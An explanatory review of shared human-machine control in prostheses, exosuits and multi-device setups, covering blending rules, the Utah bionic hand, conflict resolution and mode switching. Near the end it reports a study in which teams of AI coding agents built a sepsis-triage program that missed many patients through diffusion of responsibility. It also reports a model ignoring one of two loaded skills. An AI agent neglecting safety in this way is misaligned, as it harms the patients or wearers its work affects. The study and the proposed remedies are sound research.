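The probabilities can be misleading. If the wearer wants to push both cups out of the way, neither goal on the list is right, but their probabilities still add up to 100 percent and one of them may well rise. The list therefore needs an entry for "something else". Treating repeated readings as independent evidence causes a similar problem. Three readings of the same leftward error would raise the left cup's probability from 50 to 96 percent, in less than a tenth of a second at 33 readings a second, the slower of the two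 rates in Downey's study.

All these methods can leave the wearer struggling against a machine that has high confidence in the wrong goal. With a fixed α, the machine pulls steadily in the wrong direction, and she can learn to compensate if α is low enough. When α follows confidence, the pull is strongest when the machine is most confident in the wrong goal. Weighting several goals delays this, but the result is the same once one wrong goal has nearly all the probability.

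Losey and colleagues describe a remedy from work on robots that carry objects with people. The robot leads while its predictions are correct, but if the person keeps pushing against it, it infers that they want something else and gives way. This seems a sensible default for a worn device too, provided the wearer is strong enough to push back. For a wearer with weak muscles, the device would have to give way to less force, so a tremor or a stumble might also make it give way.

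### Dividing the task

A designer can give the wearer and the machine different parts of the job instead of averaging their commands. In one family of controllers in *Hierarchical Human-Inspired Control Strategies for Prosthetic Hands*, the wearer chooses a type of grasp by contracting muscles. The hand closes until it touches the object, then regulates the force and tightens its grip if the object slips. The wearer can still squeeze harder or let go. *A Semi-Autonomous Hierarchical Control Framework for Prosthetic Hands Inspired by Dual Streams* proposes a controller that keeps the wearer more involved by setting the force from both the hand's sensors and the wearer's muscle signals.

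Powered legs and wheelchairs often use a similar division. A person selects a mode by intending to sit, stand or walk, and the leg carries out the movement. In some brain-controlled wheelchairs, the person chooses left or right while the chair avoids obstacles. The wearer no longer has to manage every joint, but she can only choose from the actions the designer provided.

A machine can also learn its part of a task from the wearer. Thomas, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Haptic shared control improves neural efficiency during myoelectric prosthesis use*, tested a gripper controlled by electrical signals from the forearm muscles. The user first controls the gripper manually to lift a brittle object, guided by a vibration on the upper arm that grows stronger with the grip force. If the user holds the object up for a second without dropping or breaking it, the controller stores the average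 grip force. After that, a brief muscle contraction makes the gripper close automatically to the same force.

The user can cancel the closing by contracting the muscles that open the gripper, or turn off the automation with a button. If the object slips or breaks, the system returns to manual control until the user demonstrates a successful lift again. This is a good safeguard against a machine that is wrong with high confidence, although it takes effect only after a failure, which may mean a broken object.

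Thomas and colleagues compared three groups of ten volunteers without amputations:

| Group | Successful lifts | Attempts that broke the object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gripper | 36% | 15% |
| Gripper with vibration | 40% | 14% |
| Vibration and automatic closing | 59% | 7% |

The volunteers with automatic closing did not report less mental effort, and their brain activity was not significantly lower. They scored better than the standard group on "neural efficiency", but that score combines brain activity with the number of lifts, so extra lifts alone would raise it. A more practical problem is that the controller read the grip force from a sensor inside the object, which an ordinary cup doesn't have.

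Some machines leave the movement to the person and only set limits or push back. Surgical robots can block the surgeon's instrument from entering a forbidden region. Losey and colleagues describe a rehabilitation system by Mao and Agrawal in which the robot creates a virtual tunnel around the limb's intended path. The robot applies a constant push along the path and corrects the limb's position only when it leaves the tunnel.

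A patient in therapy has little reason to try if the machine can complete the exercise alone. "Assist-as-needed" controllers therefore reduce their help as the patient improves and restore it if the patient gets worse. That suits someone who wants to recover a movement, but a person who wears an exosuit to catch a train probably wants more help when she is tired, even if she could manage without it.

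A single calculation can handle both blending and limits. Beiter, Srinivasan and Leonessa (2024), in *Shared autonomy and positive power control for powered exoskeletons*, developed one for a pair of robotic arms that a person moves by holding their handles. The controller searches for the motion that best satisfies two objectives, the person's push and the machine's own plan, while keeping every joint within its range. In the simplest case, with one movement x, a machine command m and a wearer's command w, it would minimise

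α(x − m)² + (1 − α)(x − w)²

The answer is x = αm + (1 − α)w, the same blending rule as before. A limit then keeps x within the safe range, whatever the value of α.

Beiter and colleagues shift control between the wearer and an exoskeleton using a measure they call "acceptance", which tracks how well the machine's objective matches the person's. They intend the exoskeleton to learn a repetitive factory task, take over all the effort and return control when the person needs it. A stand carries the weight of the arms, so the work does not show how the exoskeleton would affect a wearer's balance.

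### The University of Utah's bionic hand

*Shared Human-Machine Control of an Intelligent Bionic Hand* (Trout, *Nature Communications*, December 2025) describes a prosthetic hand from the University of Utah that combines several of these ideas. It is the most detailed recent example of shared control in a worn device. Much of the detail is in the peer-review file, where the researchers quote their revised manuscript in their replies to three reviewers.

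Jacob George's laboratory could have automated the whole grasp, but he explains in Michigan Public's *Amputees often feel disconnected from their bionic hands* (2025) that people dislike a robotic hand that does tasks better than they could, because it feels foreign and out of their control.

The team fitted a commercial hand, the TASKA, with new fingertips. Each fingertip contains an infrared proximity sensor and a pressure sensor set in silicone. The proximity sensor detects a surface up to 1.5 mm away, and the pressure sensor gives reliable readings up to about 30 newtons. According to the University of Utah, the fingertips can detect a cotton ball landing on them.

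A small neural network uses these readings to estimate how far each finger has to move to touch the object. The machine's target for each finger is the position where it first touches the object, with almost no force. Because each finger has its own target, the hand can fit around a ball or a cup without the wearer controlling each finger precisely.

The wearer's command comes from 32 electrodes on the forearm. To calibrate the system, participants tried to move their intact or missing fingers along with the prosthesis as it went through a set of movements. The team then trained a Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, to translate muscle activity into a position for each finger. They repeated the calibration each day a participant put on the device.

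#### Why a fixed blend did not work

The researchers first tried the blending rule with fixed weights. It worked badly because fingertip sensors can locate an object but can't detect how hard the wearer wants to squeeze it. The machine kept commanding the fingers to stay at the point of first contact while the wearer tried to close them further.

Trout gives a numerical example in which 0 is an open finger and 1 is a closed one, and the wearer and the machine each have half the control. If the machine commands 0.5 and the wearer wants 0.6, the wearer has to work harder and command 0.7. If the machine commands 0.8, even the wearer's maximum effort of 1 closes the finger only to 0.9, so the wearer can't make a full fist.

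The final controller lets the machine bring the finger to the point of contact and gives the wearer all the movement that remains. In simplified form, the rule for closing is

position = c + (1 − c) × f(h)

Here c is the contact position, h is the wearer's closing command from 0 to 1, and f is a curve that rises slowly at first, which gives finer control of a light grip. If the finger touches the object at c = 0.75, the wearer's whole range covers the last quarter of the movement, so an unintended twitch moves the finger only a quarter as far as it otherwise would, even without the curve. Full effort still closes the finger completely. The wearer can also open the hand from the point of contact, and has sole control when the sensors detect nothing.

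Trout told the reviewers that the machine does not set the grip force and that whether an object breaks is up to the user. The curve softens weak and medium signals, but a wearer who squeezes hard enough will still crush the cup. Petrova (2025), in *New AI system reduces the mental effort of using bionic hands*, instead describes the machine as a safety net that moderates the force even if the wearer sends a strong signal.

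The replies also state that the user keeps full control of the hand, while the manuscript states that neither the human nor the machine is ever entirely in control. The manuscript's description is more accurate, because the wearer controls the squeeze but gives up some control over where each finger goes before it touches anything.

#### What the tests found

Nine people with intact limbs and four with amputations between the elbow and the wrist took part, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2025). The people with intact limbs had never used a prosthesis. They moved a "fragile" block over a barrier with a pinch grip, and held a ball for as long as they could. The block contained a force sensor and made a sound if squeezed too hard. The amputees held a similar object without dropping it or exceeding 15 newtons. They also tried everyday tasks such as lifting a disposable cup, moving an egg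 and picking up a sheet of paper.

Petrova reports that participants with shared control broke the block and dropped the ball less often, and held the ball for longer. More fingers touched the ball on average, which made the grip more stable.

The cup task produced the most striking result, but from very few trials. One amputee tried to lift a cup that collapsed at about 7 newtons, mime a sip and put it down, six times with shared control and six times without. He succeeded four times with shared control and never without it, crushing the cup in five of the six unaided attempts. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on these 12 trials gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The task took 7.6 seconds with shared control and 9.7 without, which was not a significant difference either.

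Michigan Public reports the cup result as if it came from all four amputees. All four tried everyday tasks, but the researchers counted successes for only one of them, and only after a reviewer complained that the original manuscript merely described these tasks. The reviewer asked how many eggs each person broke, but the researchers did not include those numbers in their reply.

To measure mental effort, the researchers had participants press a button whenever they felt a vibration, since people respond more slowly when the main task takes more of their attention. Shared control shortened response times by about 60 milliseconds for people with intact limbs as they held the ball, and by about 120 milliseconds for the amputees with the fragile object. The researchers describe these as reductions of 29 and 24 percent in cognitive burden, relative to the range of response times.

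One reviewer thought that 60 milliseconds was weak evidence. Trout replied that driving researchers treat a change of 50 milliseconds as a sign that a task is noticeably harder, and compared 120 milliseconds to the difference between using a car radio while driving and while parked. The comparison makes the amputees' result look useful, although it comes from four people.

#### What remains uncertain

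The laboratory tests were short, and participants had one to 15 minutes to practise before each block of trials. On the fragile-block task, they improved with repetition when they controlled the hand alone, but not with shared control. Longer practice might therefore narrow the gap. The machine's contribution may also make the hand harder to learn, because the wearer can't easily tell which part of a movement was her own.

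The reviewers objected that current commercial prostheses have far fewer than 32 electrodes and that many lack suitable fingertip sensors. Two of the four amputees normally used body-powered devices, and one reviewer doubted that such users would benefit. Trout argued that they might benefit most, because many people choose body-powered devices to avoid the mental effort of electronic ones.

Another reviewer pointed out that someone screwing on a bottle cap has to keep changing the position and force of the fingers, and that a machine drawing them towards the cap could get in the way. The researchers agreed that this needed further study. They also considered a wearer who surrounds an object with the fingers but does not want to grasp it. The fingers would move in to touch the object, and the wearer would have to work to hold them open. The researchers think this would be uncommon. It might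 happen more often than they expect when someone reaches into a crowded cupboard, although the sensors' short range should help.

### Matching the division to the task

No study in this group compared all these arrangements on the same task, so the matches in the table are judgements based on separate experiments and on how each rule works.

| Division | Tasks it suits | What the wearer loses | What happens when the machine is confidently wrong |
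|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blend | Steering towards a target that the machine can identify reliably | Part of her range of movement | A steady drag, which she can cancel only if α is low |
| Blend that follows confidence | Reaching for objects with a weak or noisy control signal | Influence as the hand nears the object | The drag grows as she approaches the wrong object |
| Wearer chooses, machine executes | Familiar grasps; sitting, standing and walking | Movements that are not on the menu | The device carries out the wrong action unless she cancels it |
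| Machine finds contact, wearer squeezes | Holding fragile objects of different shapes | Exact placement of the fingers | She has to hold the fingers open |
| Limits only | Movements she can make herself but that have dangerous extremes | Any movement beyond the limit, even for a good reason | The machine blocks a safe movement or allows a harmful one |
| Help that fades as she improves | Therapy and training | Ease | She gets too little help, or too much to learn from |

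For the exosuit on the staircase, a combination seems best. The woman decides when and where to step, the suit calculates the timing and size of the pull, and a fixed limit caps the force. She loses direct control over how much help she gets at each step, which is acceptable if she can change the overall level and has felt the maximum force beforehand. Letting the pull grow with the machine's confidence would be riskier, because a confident mistake on the way down would produce the strongest pull.

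Most of the evidence comes from hands and arms, and the practice of handing control to the user when the goal is unclear may not carry over to legs. When a robotic arm's controller can't reliably predict the goal, it can set α to zero and leave the movement to the user. The worst result is that the user fails to pick up a cube. An exosuit can't safely do that mid-step, for the same reason that its permission shouldn't expire on the stairs. It should reduce its pull gradually, or wait until both feet are on the ground.

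## Resolving conflicts between agents that serve the same wearer

The rules for sharing control with one machine do not fully cover cases where a second machine acts on the same person. Both machines can work well and stay within their mandates but still interfere with each other. A designer's options depend on what the machines are competing for.

### What the agents compete for

Agents can conflict when they act on the same joint. If a motor and a muscle stimulator both bend the elbow, two moderate torques can add up to an excessive one. If they work in opposite directions, the arm stiffens and barely moves. Devices on different joints can also conflict, as when a hip exosuit and a powered prosthetic ankle on the same leg both affect the wearer's balance.

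Other conflicts involve body chemistry. Suppose a wearer's insulin pump and AI glasses read the same glucose sensor, and both predict that her blood sugar will soon be too low. The pump cuts her insulin, and the glasses tell her to drink some juice. Either response might be right by itself, but together they could push her blood sugar too high. This conflict is harder to manage than one at a joint because insulin keeps working for hours after the pump delivers it, and no agent can take a dose back.

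Conflicts over hearing are easy to confuse with conflicts over attention. On the staircase, a ringtone can drown out a platform announcement. The designer could resolve this conflict over hearing by replacing the ringtone with a buzz on the wrist, but the buzz would still draw the woman's attention away from the next step.

Agents can also pursue incompatible goals. A physiotherapist may have set the exosuit to reduce its help so that the woman's muscles get stronger, while the glasses plan a route that assumes full help so that she catches her train. The right choice depends on whether she cares more about the exercise or the train that day, so better sensors won't settle the conflict.

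### Parts that work alone and fail together

Software engineers call this kind of failure a feature interaction. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) describes it as independently developed components affecting each other in unanticipated ways. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) gives the example of an email program with separate features for encrypting outgoing mail, decrypting incoming mail and forwarding it. Each feature works on its own, but if the program decrypts a confidential message and forwards it to someone whose encryption key it lacks, the message goes out unencrypted.

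Ideally, engineers would find such problems by reading each feature's own specification, but *Feature-Aware Verification* describes this as an open problem. The specification for encryption should not have to mention every feature that someone might add later. Similarly, a hearing-aid maker can't list every exosuit its customers might wear.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five devices form 10 pairs. If each device has four modes, there are 160 pairs of modes to check, even before considering three devices at once. A designer therefore has to start with the combinations that could hurt someone, such as any two devices that affect balance.

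A coordinator built on a language model could have a feature interaction too. Each maker might supply written instructions for its device, much like the "skills" that people install in coding agents. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) tested what happens when a model has two skills for the same job in its context. In one example, the model followed all six rules of one skill but only the shared rule from the other, ignoring even rules that conflicted with nothing. Changing the loading order made no difference, but merging the two files into one made the model follow the rules of both. These were coding jobs, so the result may not carry over to a coordinator for worn devices. Still, it seems wise to write one set of instructions for the coordinator instead of pasting in a separate set from each maker.

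### How the wearer's share shrinks

The wearer can lose control even when the agents agree. Suppose she steers an extra robotic arm that runs three programs from different suppliers. One steers the arm towards objects, another away from obstacles, and a third towards postures that save battery. Each program treats the command it receives as the wearer's and blends in its own with a weight α of 0.4.

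The first program leaves the wearer 60 percent of the command. The second keeps 60 percent of what it receives, so the wearer's share falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. If each program takes a share α of its input, the wearer's share after n programs is (1 − α)^n.

| Programs in sequence | Wearer | First program | Second program | Third program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | – | – |
| 2 | 36% | 24% | 40% | – |
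| 3 | 21.6% | 14.4% | 24% | 40% |

Each supplier left the wearer 60 percent of what it took to be her command, so she ended up with a share of about 22 percent, which none of them chose. The last program gets nearly twice her share simply because it comes last.

The effect is large when the programs make the same mistake. Suppose she pushes forward as hard as she can and every program commands full speed backwards. With one program, the arm still moves forward at 20 percent of full speed. With two, it moves backwards at 28 percent, and with three, at 57 percent.

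The formula assumes that the programs act one after another on the same quantity, with the same fixed weight, and that their commands don't depend on hers. If the weights differ, her share is the product of all the (1 − α) terms. A program that sets its weight to zero when it has nothing to add doesn't reduce her share. If a program's command matches hers, her calculated share shrinks, but the arm still goes where she steers it. The formula does not apply to a motor and a stimulator that add their torques at the same elbow. These figures come from arithmetic, not from an experiment with wearers.

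A designer can prevent the erosion by reserving a fixed share s for the wearer and dividing the rest among the agents:

output = s × wearer + (1 − s) × weighted average of the agents' commands

With s = 0.6, her share stays at 60 percent however many agents join. In the extreme case above, the arm keeps moving forward at 20 percent of full speed. But the agents share the remaining 40 percent, so each new agent leaves less for the others. If three agents split it equally, each gets about 13 percent, including the one that steers the arm away from her face. The designer can give that agent a larger share, or give the whole 40 percent to whichever agent matters most at the time.

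The suppliers could get the same result with the programs in sequence by lowering each α to about 0.16, because 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.6. But each supplier would have to know how many other programs are in the chain, so in practice a reserved share needs one component that receives all the commands.

### Ways to settle a conflict

Someone must also be able to impose a rule on all the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The woman on the staircase has devices from three makers that have not agreed on common rules, so she can apply a rule to a device only if its settings allow it.

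The simplest rule is a fixed priority, like Phonak's rule that calls come first. It typically fails by ignoring the lower-priority agent entirely, even when that agent's job matters too. Chu and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that carries an organ for transplant. Turbulence drains the battery to 10 percent, and a safety feature directs the drone to the nearest landing place. The delivery feature continues to direct it to the hospital. If landing has priority, the drone survives but the organ may not arrive in time.

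Chu and colleagues propose relaxing the requirements instead of discarding one. The drone could land at 5 percent instead of 10, or fly more slowly and land at 8. Their software calculates how close the drone is to breaking each requirement, then looks for the smallest relaxation that removes the conflict. The operator can set a limit, such as never going below 5 percent. They tested the method on four drone features in simulation.

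A wearer's devices could use the same idea for comfort, for example by lowering the volume of a call enough for the wearer to hear an announcement. It is less suitable for safety margins, because several conflicts could each use up a little of the same margin and leave none when the wearer needs it. A designer should therefore mark some requirements as fixed, including the maximum pull from the woman's last fitting.

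With exclusive access, only one agent at a time may use a joint or a sound channel. This prevents collisions, but an agent that crashes or takes too long can lock out the others. If the glasses are reading out a long email, a warning about a wet step has to wait. The designer therefore needs to set a time limit and make an exception for urgent warnings. Exclusive access also covers only the resources the designer thought to include. If only the pump may change the insulin dose, the glasses can still recommend juice, which raises blood sugar.

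Joint optimisation searches for the combination of actions that best meets all the agents' requests within fixed limits. It can find compromises that a priority list would miss. It fails when the calculation leaves something out, such as a tired muscle or the wearer's wish to do the work herself. Sometimes no combination satisfies all the limits, so the designer must decide in advance what the devices do in that case.

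The remaining option is to ask the wearer, which suits conflicts over goals but takes up her attention. The glasses could ask at breakfast whether exercise or catching the train matters more today. Her answer may be out of date by the time she reaches the stairs, so she needs an easy way to change it.

The table gives a starting point for each type of conflict. The matches are judgements and have no comparative trial behind them.

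| Conflict over | Rule to try first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A joint | Joint optimisation within fixed limits | The muscles tire and the calculation ignores it |
| Body chemistry | Exclusive access for the pump, with other agents only sending it information | The wearer follows advice from another agent |
| Hearing | Fixed priority for urgent warnings | False alarms interrupt her too often |
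| Attention | A limit on how much reaches her at once | A useful message comes too late |
| A goal | Asking her beforehand | She changes her mind |

### Motors and muscle stimulation on one limb

Engineers already combine an exoskeleton's motors with functional electrical stimulation on the same arm. In stimulation, electrodes on the skin make the wearer's own muscles contract. This exercises muscles that the motors would leave passive, but it is tiring and lacks the motors' precision. *Recent Advances in Sensor-Based Upper-Limb and Hand Exoskeletons for Post-Stroke Rehabilitation* describes two layouts. In one, both act on the same joint. In the other, which is a form of exclusive access, the robot moves the upper part of the arm while stimulation works further down.

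*Cooperative Control of Hybrid FES-Exoskeleton* (Kavianirad, Endo and colleagues, 2025) combines functional electrical stimulation (FES) and an exoskeleton at the elbow. One controller calculates the total torque the elbow needs, and an allocator divides it between the two. Whenever the allocator adds torque to one, it subtracts the same amount from the other, so in theory the total, and therefore the movement, stays the same.

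Suppose the elbow needs 5 newton-metres and the therapist prefers stimulation, but the muscle can produce only 3 at that angle. The allocator assigns the other 2 to the motor. A fixed 90-10 split would require 4.5 from the muscle, which it can't produce. The allocator also limits how fast the stimulation changes, because muscle responds slowly. Kavianirad and colleagues prefer this method to full optimisation, which needs more computation and tuning.

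In Kavianirad and colleagues' example result, the elbow followed the intended path with a typical error of 3.76 degrees, compared with 4.57 degrees for a fixed split with the same average share of stimulation. Stimulation supplied about 90 percent of the torque on average. The participant sat passively, so the test did not show what happens when the wearer wants to move differently. The researchers also did not test muscle fatigue, although their method could allow for it.

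*Merging neural stimulation and exoskeletons to enhance sensorimotor hand functions* (Cimolato, Cekić and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement, SensoExo, used with 14 people who had had a stroke, spinal cord injury or brain injury. It combines a motorised hand exoskeleton with a sleeve of electrodes. The motors lead and the muscle stimulation follows, at one of three strengths set by the motor torque. The sleeve stimulates only the muscles that close the fingers while the hand closes, and only those that open them while it opens, so the two actuators are designed never to work against each other.

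The stimulation did conflict with the wearer's own muscles in the seven participants who could still move their fingers fairly well. It disrupted their grasp, so the researchers left it out for them. The other seven, who had less than half the normal range of finger movement, received the stimulation and operated the system with buttons under the other hand. The researchers had chosen the 50 percent threshold beforehand, based on clinical judgement. This is a useful precedent because removing one of the agents may be the best way to resolve a conflict.

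For the seven who received muscle stimulation, finger movement rose from 6 percent of the healthy range unaided to 32 percent with the motors and 52 percent with motors and stimulation together. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the improvement over no help was statistically significant. Adding stimulation to the motors is promising, but its benefit is uncertain. In repetitive tasks, adding stimulation also reduced the current the motors needed by 30 percent.

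Eight participants then moved objects over a barrier. With bulky objects, they succeeded in 44 percent of attempts unaided, 85 percent with the exoskeleton and 90 percent with the full system. Comparing the exoskeleton with the full system does not isolate the effect of the second actuator, muscle stimulation, because only four of the eight received it and the full system also gave everyone artificial touch through electrodes over the nerves. Cimolato and colleagues describe the results as early evidence. Pain, fatigue and spasms often interrupted the sessions, and calibration sometimes took 15 minutes.

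In each project, a single team designed the two actuators to work together, so neither project shows how a motor from one company would work with a stimulator from another.

### Choosing which messages reach the wearer

For messages, a coordinator can set a limit on how much the wearer has to listen to. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scene Description*, propose such a design for blind people in virtual worlds. In their system, MetaBlind, eight agents handle jobs such as navigation, conversation and safety, but none may speak to the user directly. They send candidate messages to a coordinator, which first picks out the safety messages that it must deliver. It then gives each of the others a score:

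score = w₁R + w₂G + w₃T + w₄C + w₅U − w₆L

R is relevance to safety, G relevance to the user's current goal, T urgency, C the agent's confidence, U relevance to the user's preferences, and L the listening load. The weights w₁ to w₆ set how much each factor counts. The coordinator looks for the set of messages with the highest total score whose combined load fits within a budget. To save time, it adds messages in order of score divided by load, highest first, until no more fit.

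Suppose the woman on the stairs had such a coordinator, with all weights equal to 1 and a budget of 0.8. A warning about a wet step is mandatory and has a load of 0.2, which leaves 0.6 of the budget. The values below are invented.

| Message | R | G | T | C | U | L | Score | Score ÷ load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her train has changed platform | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
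| Her daughter is calling | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| She has an appointment tomorrow | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| The exosuit battery is at 40% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 18.0 |

The shortcut picks the battery message first and then the call, for a total score of 4.4. The remaining load of 0.2 is too little for the platform change. But the battery message and the platform change fit exactly and score 4.5. The shortcut would therefore ring her phone and send her to the wrong platform. Syed and colleagues consider it adequate because there are few messages at a time. But with so few messages, the coordinator doesn't need the shortcut. It could check every combination, since four optional messages have only 16 and eight have 256.

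Another weakness in the example is that the battery message gets in partly because the exosuit reports its own battery level with high confidence. That confidence supplies more than half of the message's points before the deduction for load. Confidence should make a relevant message more trustworthy, but here it raises the score of an irrelevant one. Multiplying relevance by confidence might work better than adding them. The budget also doesn't cover the case where the mandatory warnings alone exceed it. A designer would have to let them exceed the limit or shorten them, perhaps to a tone from the direction of the hazard.

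Syed and colleagues have not built a prototype or tested the design with users. They propose comparing it with a single assistant that uses the same models, and with a version that has the same eight agents but no budget. They name results that would count against the design, including warnings that arrive too late and users who miss information they wanted. They think the most plausible failure is that users would report the same workload with and without the coordinator.

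Moving the idea from virtual worlds to a real staircase adds problems. Software in a virtual room may have an exact map of every obstacle, while the woman's glasses have to recognise a wet step from a camera image. The hearing aids, phone and exosuit would also have to give up their direct access to her ears, which their makers may resist. And if the coordinator failed, it could silence every warning at once.

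### Who looks after the whole

A coordinator can resolve only the conflicts that some agent notices and reports. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, show how teams of AI agents can overlook a problem that an agent working alone would have dealt with. They compared single agents with teams on two software tasks and ten consulting tasks, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. All the agents in a team ran on the same model and cooperated. On the software tasks, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coders.

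In one software task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average to $1,445.

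Teams of agents often made worse choices than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the other software task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same model would do on another.

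Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, and when they saw that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This strongly supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. The same behaviours explained only about 16 percent of the gap in the news task.

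Mutual review, a group chat, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not work reliably. In the best remedy, the manager made one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and the power to change any file, and also wrote a safety specification before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this raised the score by 32 points over the ordinary team, slightly more than using a single agent did. On the news task, it brought teams to within a few points of the single agent, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. In the consulting tasks, where teams wrote proposals for clients whose requests were sometimes unethical, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap between teams and single agents.

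This is only indirect evidence about worn devices. The agents wrote code and proposals, exchanged messages and could inspect each other's work. An exosuit and a hearing aid usually can't communicate at all, and a motor controller cannot detect that a phone call has startled the wearer. The agents also had time to test and revise, while a mistimed pull does its harm in a fraction of a second. Nobody was wearing what the agents produced or could resist it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their teams had one set of goals, so the study does not cover devices whose makers have different goals.

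A safety lead is still worth trying, but with less power. The lead coder could edit any file, and a coordinator with equivalent power could move the woman's legs, which her mandate forbids the glasses to do. It may be enough to let the coordinator delay a message, lower a volume or block an increase in the exosuit's pull, but not let it start a movement or suddenly remove support. Someone must also test the whole system, which was the lead coder's other job. For the staircase, that means putting all three devices on one person and phoning her as she walks down, with someone ready to catch her.

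## Switching automatically from one service to another

When the woman starts down the stairs, her exosuit changes from level walking to descent, and when her phone rings, her hearing aids change programs. Both are examples of automatic switching, in which a system changes the service or operating mode without a command from the wearer. A switch can go wrong even if both services work well, because it can come too early, too late or without the wearer's knowledge.

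### The steps of a switch

A complete switch has six steps:

1. **Detect a change.** The thigh sensors pick up a movement that no longer fits level walking.
2. **Classify it.** Software estimates whether the wearer is starting down a staircase, sitting down or stepping off a kerb.
3. **Decide.** A rule determines whether the evidence justifies a switch.
4. **Transfer the state.** The new service receives what it needs from the old one, such as a destination or a volume setting.
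5. **Tell the wearer.** A sound, a vibration or a few words let her know which service is now running.
6. **Allow return.** The old service stays ready, so that she can go back to it.

*AI for Service* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the first two steps as separate problems. Someone who stops watching a film may have taken a phone call or just left the room for a moment, and each calls for a different response. A system could detect every pause and still start the wrong service. Some products skip the second step. Phonak's hearing aids, for instance, start streaming at any sound from the phone without working out whether it matters.

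When one service hands over to another, it should pass on information but not authority. If the glasses switch from giving directions to writing a message, the messaging agent may need to know where the wearer is going, but it still has to stay within what it was itself authorized to do. In a device that moves the body, the handover also has to account for the device's physical state. When the exosuit switches to a new pattern, that pattern has to start from the cord's current position and tension, or the wearer will feel a jerk.

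### Manual, suggested and automatic switching

With manual switching, the wearer always knows that a change is coming because she ordered it, but ordering it takes time and attention. In 2016, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa measured the time people spent switching modes while using a joystick to control a robotic arm that they did not wear. A joystick can control only a few of the arm's movements at once, so users had to keep changing modes, which took 17.4 percent of the task time even for people without disabilities. That figure is dated and specific to one kind of joystick control, so it is a poor guide to how long a wearer would need to give her glasses a spoken command.

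Many commercial leg devices kept manual switching. Tucker and colleagues presume that makers preferred it because an unambiguous switch is safer than a seamless one that may be wrong.

Automatic systems also tend to fail for people who move in unusual ways. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a unilateral hip flexion exosuit to aid paretic limb advancement*, had therapists use a hip exosuit with 14 hospital patients who had recently had a stroke. In automatic mode, the suit timed its pull from the landing of the patient's stronger leg. In the other mode, the therapist started and stopped each pull with a button. The therapists were told to try automatic mode first, but they used the button in 49 of 70 sessions because the patients' steps were too slow or irregular. The button controlled when the suit helped, not which service was active, and the patient did not hold it.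 Even so, the result suggests that a device needs a manual option for the people who need help most.

Between the two lies suggested switching, in which the system proposes a change and the wearer accepts or refuses it.

| | Manual | Suggested | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the wearer does | Gives a command | Answers a proposal | Nothing, unless the switch is wrong |
| Main cost | Effort for every switch | An interruption, even for a bad proposal | Surprise, or the wrong service |
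| If she is distracted | The old service continues | The old service continues | The new service starts |
| Changes it suits | Rare ones with serious consequences | Ones that depend on her wishes | Frequent ones that she has no time to announce |

### How strong the evidence has to be

The decision in the third step depends on the costs of two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the new service is right, C_wrong the cost of a mistaken switch, and C_stay the cost of missing a switch that should have happened. Switching is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Staying has an expected cost of p × C_stay. The system should switch when

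(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_stay

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_stay)

If a mistaken switch is nine times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If both are equally bad, it falls to 0.5.

A mistaken switch can do more harm than a missed one in one direction and less in the other, which a single accuracy target for every switch would ignore. Suppose the exosuit's full pull on a descending staircase does four times as much harm as a weak pull on level ground. In level mode, a mistaken switch to descent then does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 4, so the suit should ease off once the probability that the wearer is on her way down exceeds 0.2. To return to level mode, it needs a probability above 0.8 that the ground is flat.

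Both thresholds describe the same boundary, a 20 percent chance of descent. If the estimate hovers around 20 percent, the suit will keep changing its pull. A designer can prevent this by adding a penalty, K, for the disturbance that every switch causes, even a correct one. The threshold then becomes (C_wrong + K) / (C_wrong + C_stay). With K = 0.5, the suit enters descent mode when the chance of stairs rises above 30 percent and leaves it only when the chance falls below 10 percent. Between those values, it stays in its current mode. If K is larger than C_stay, the threshold is above 1 and the system should never make that switch by itself.

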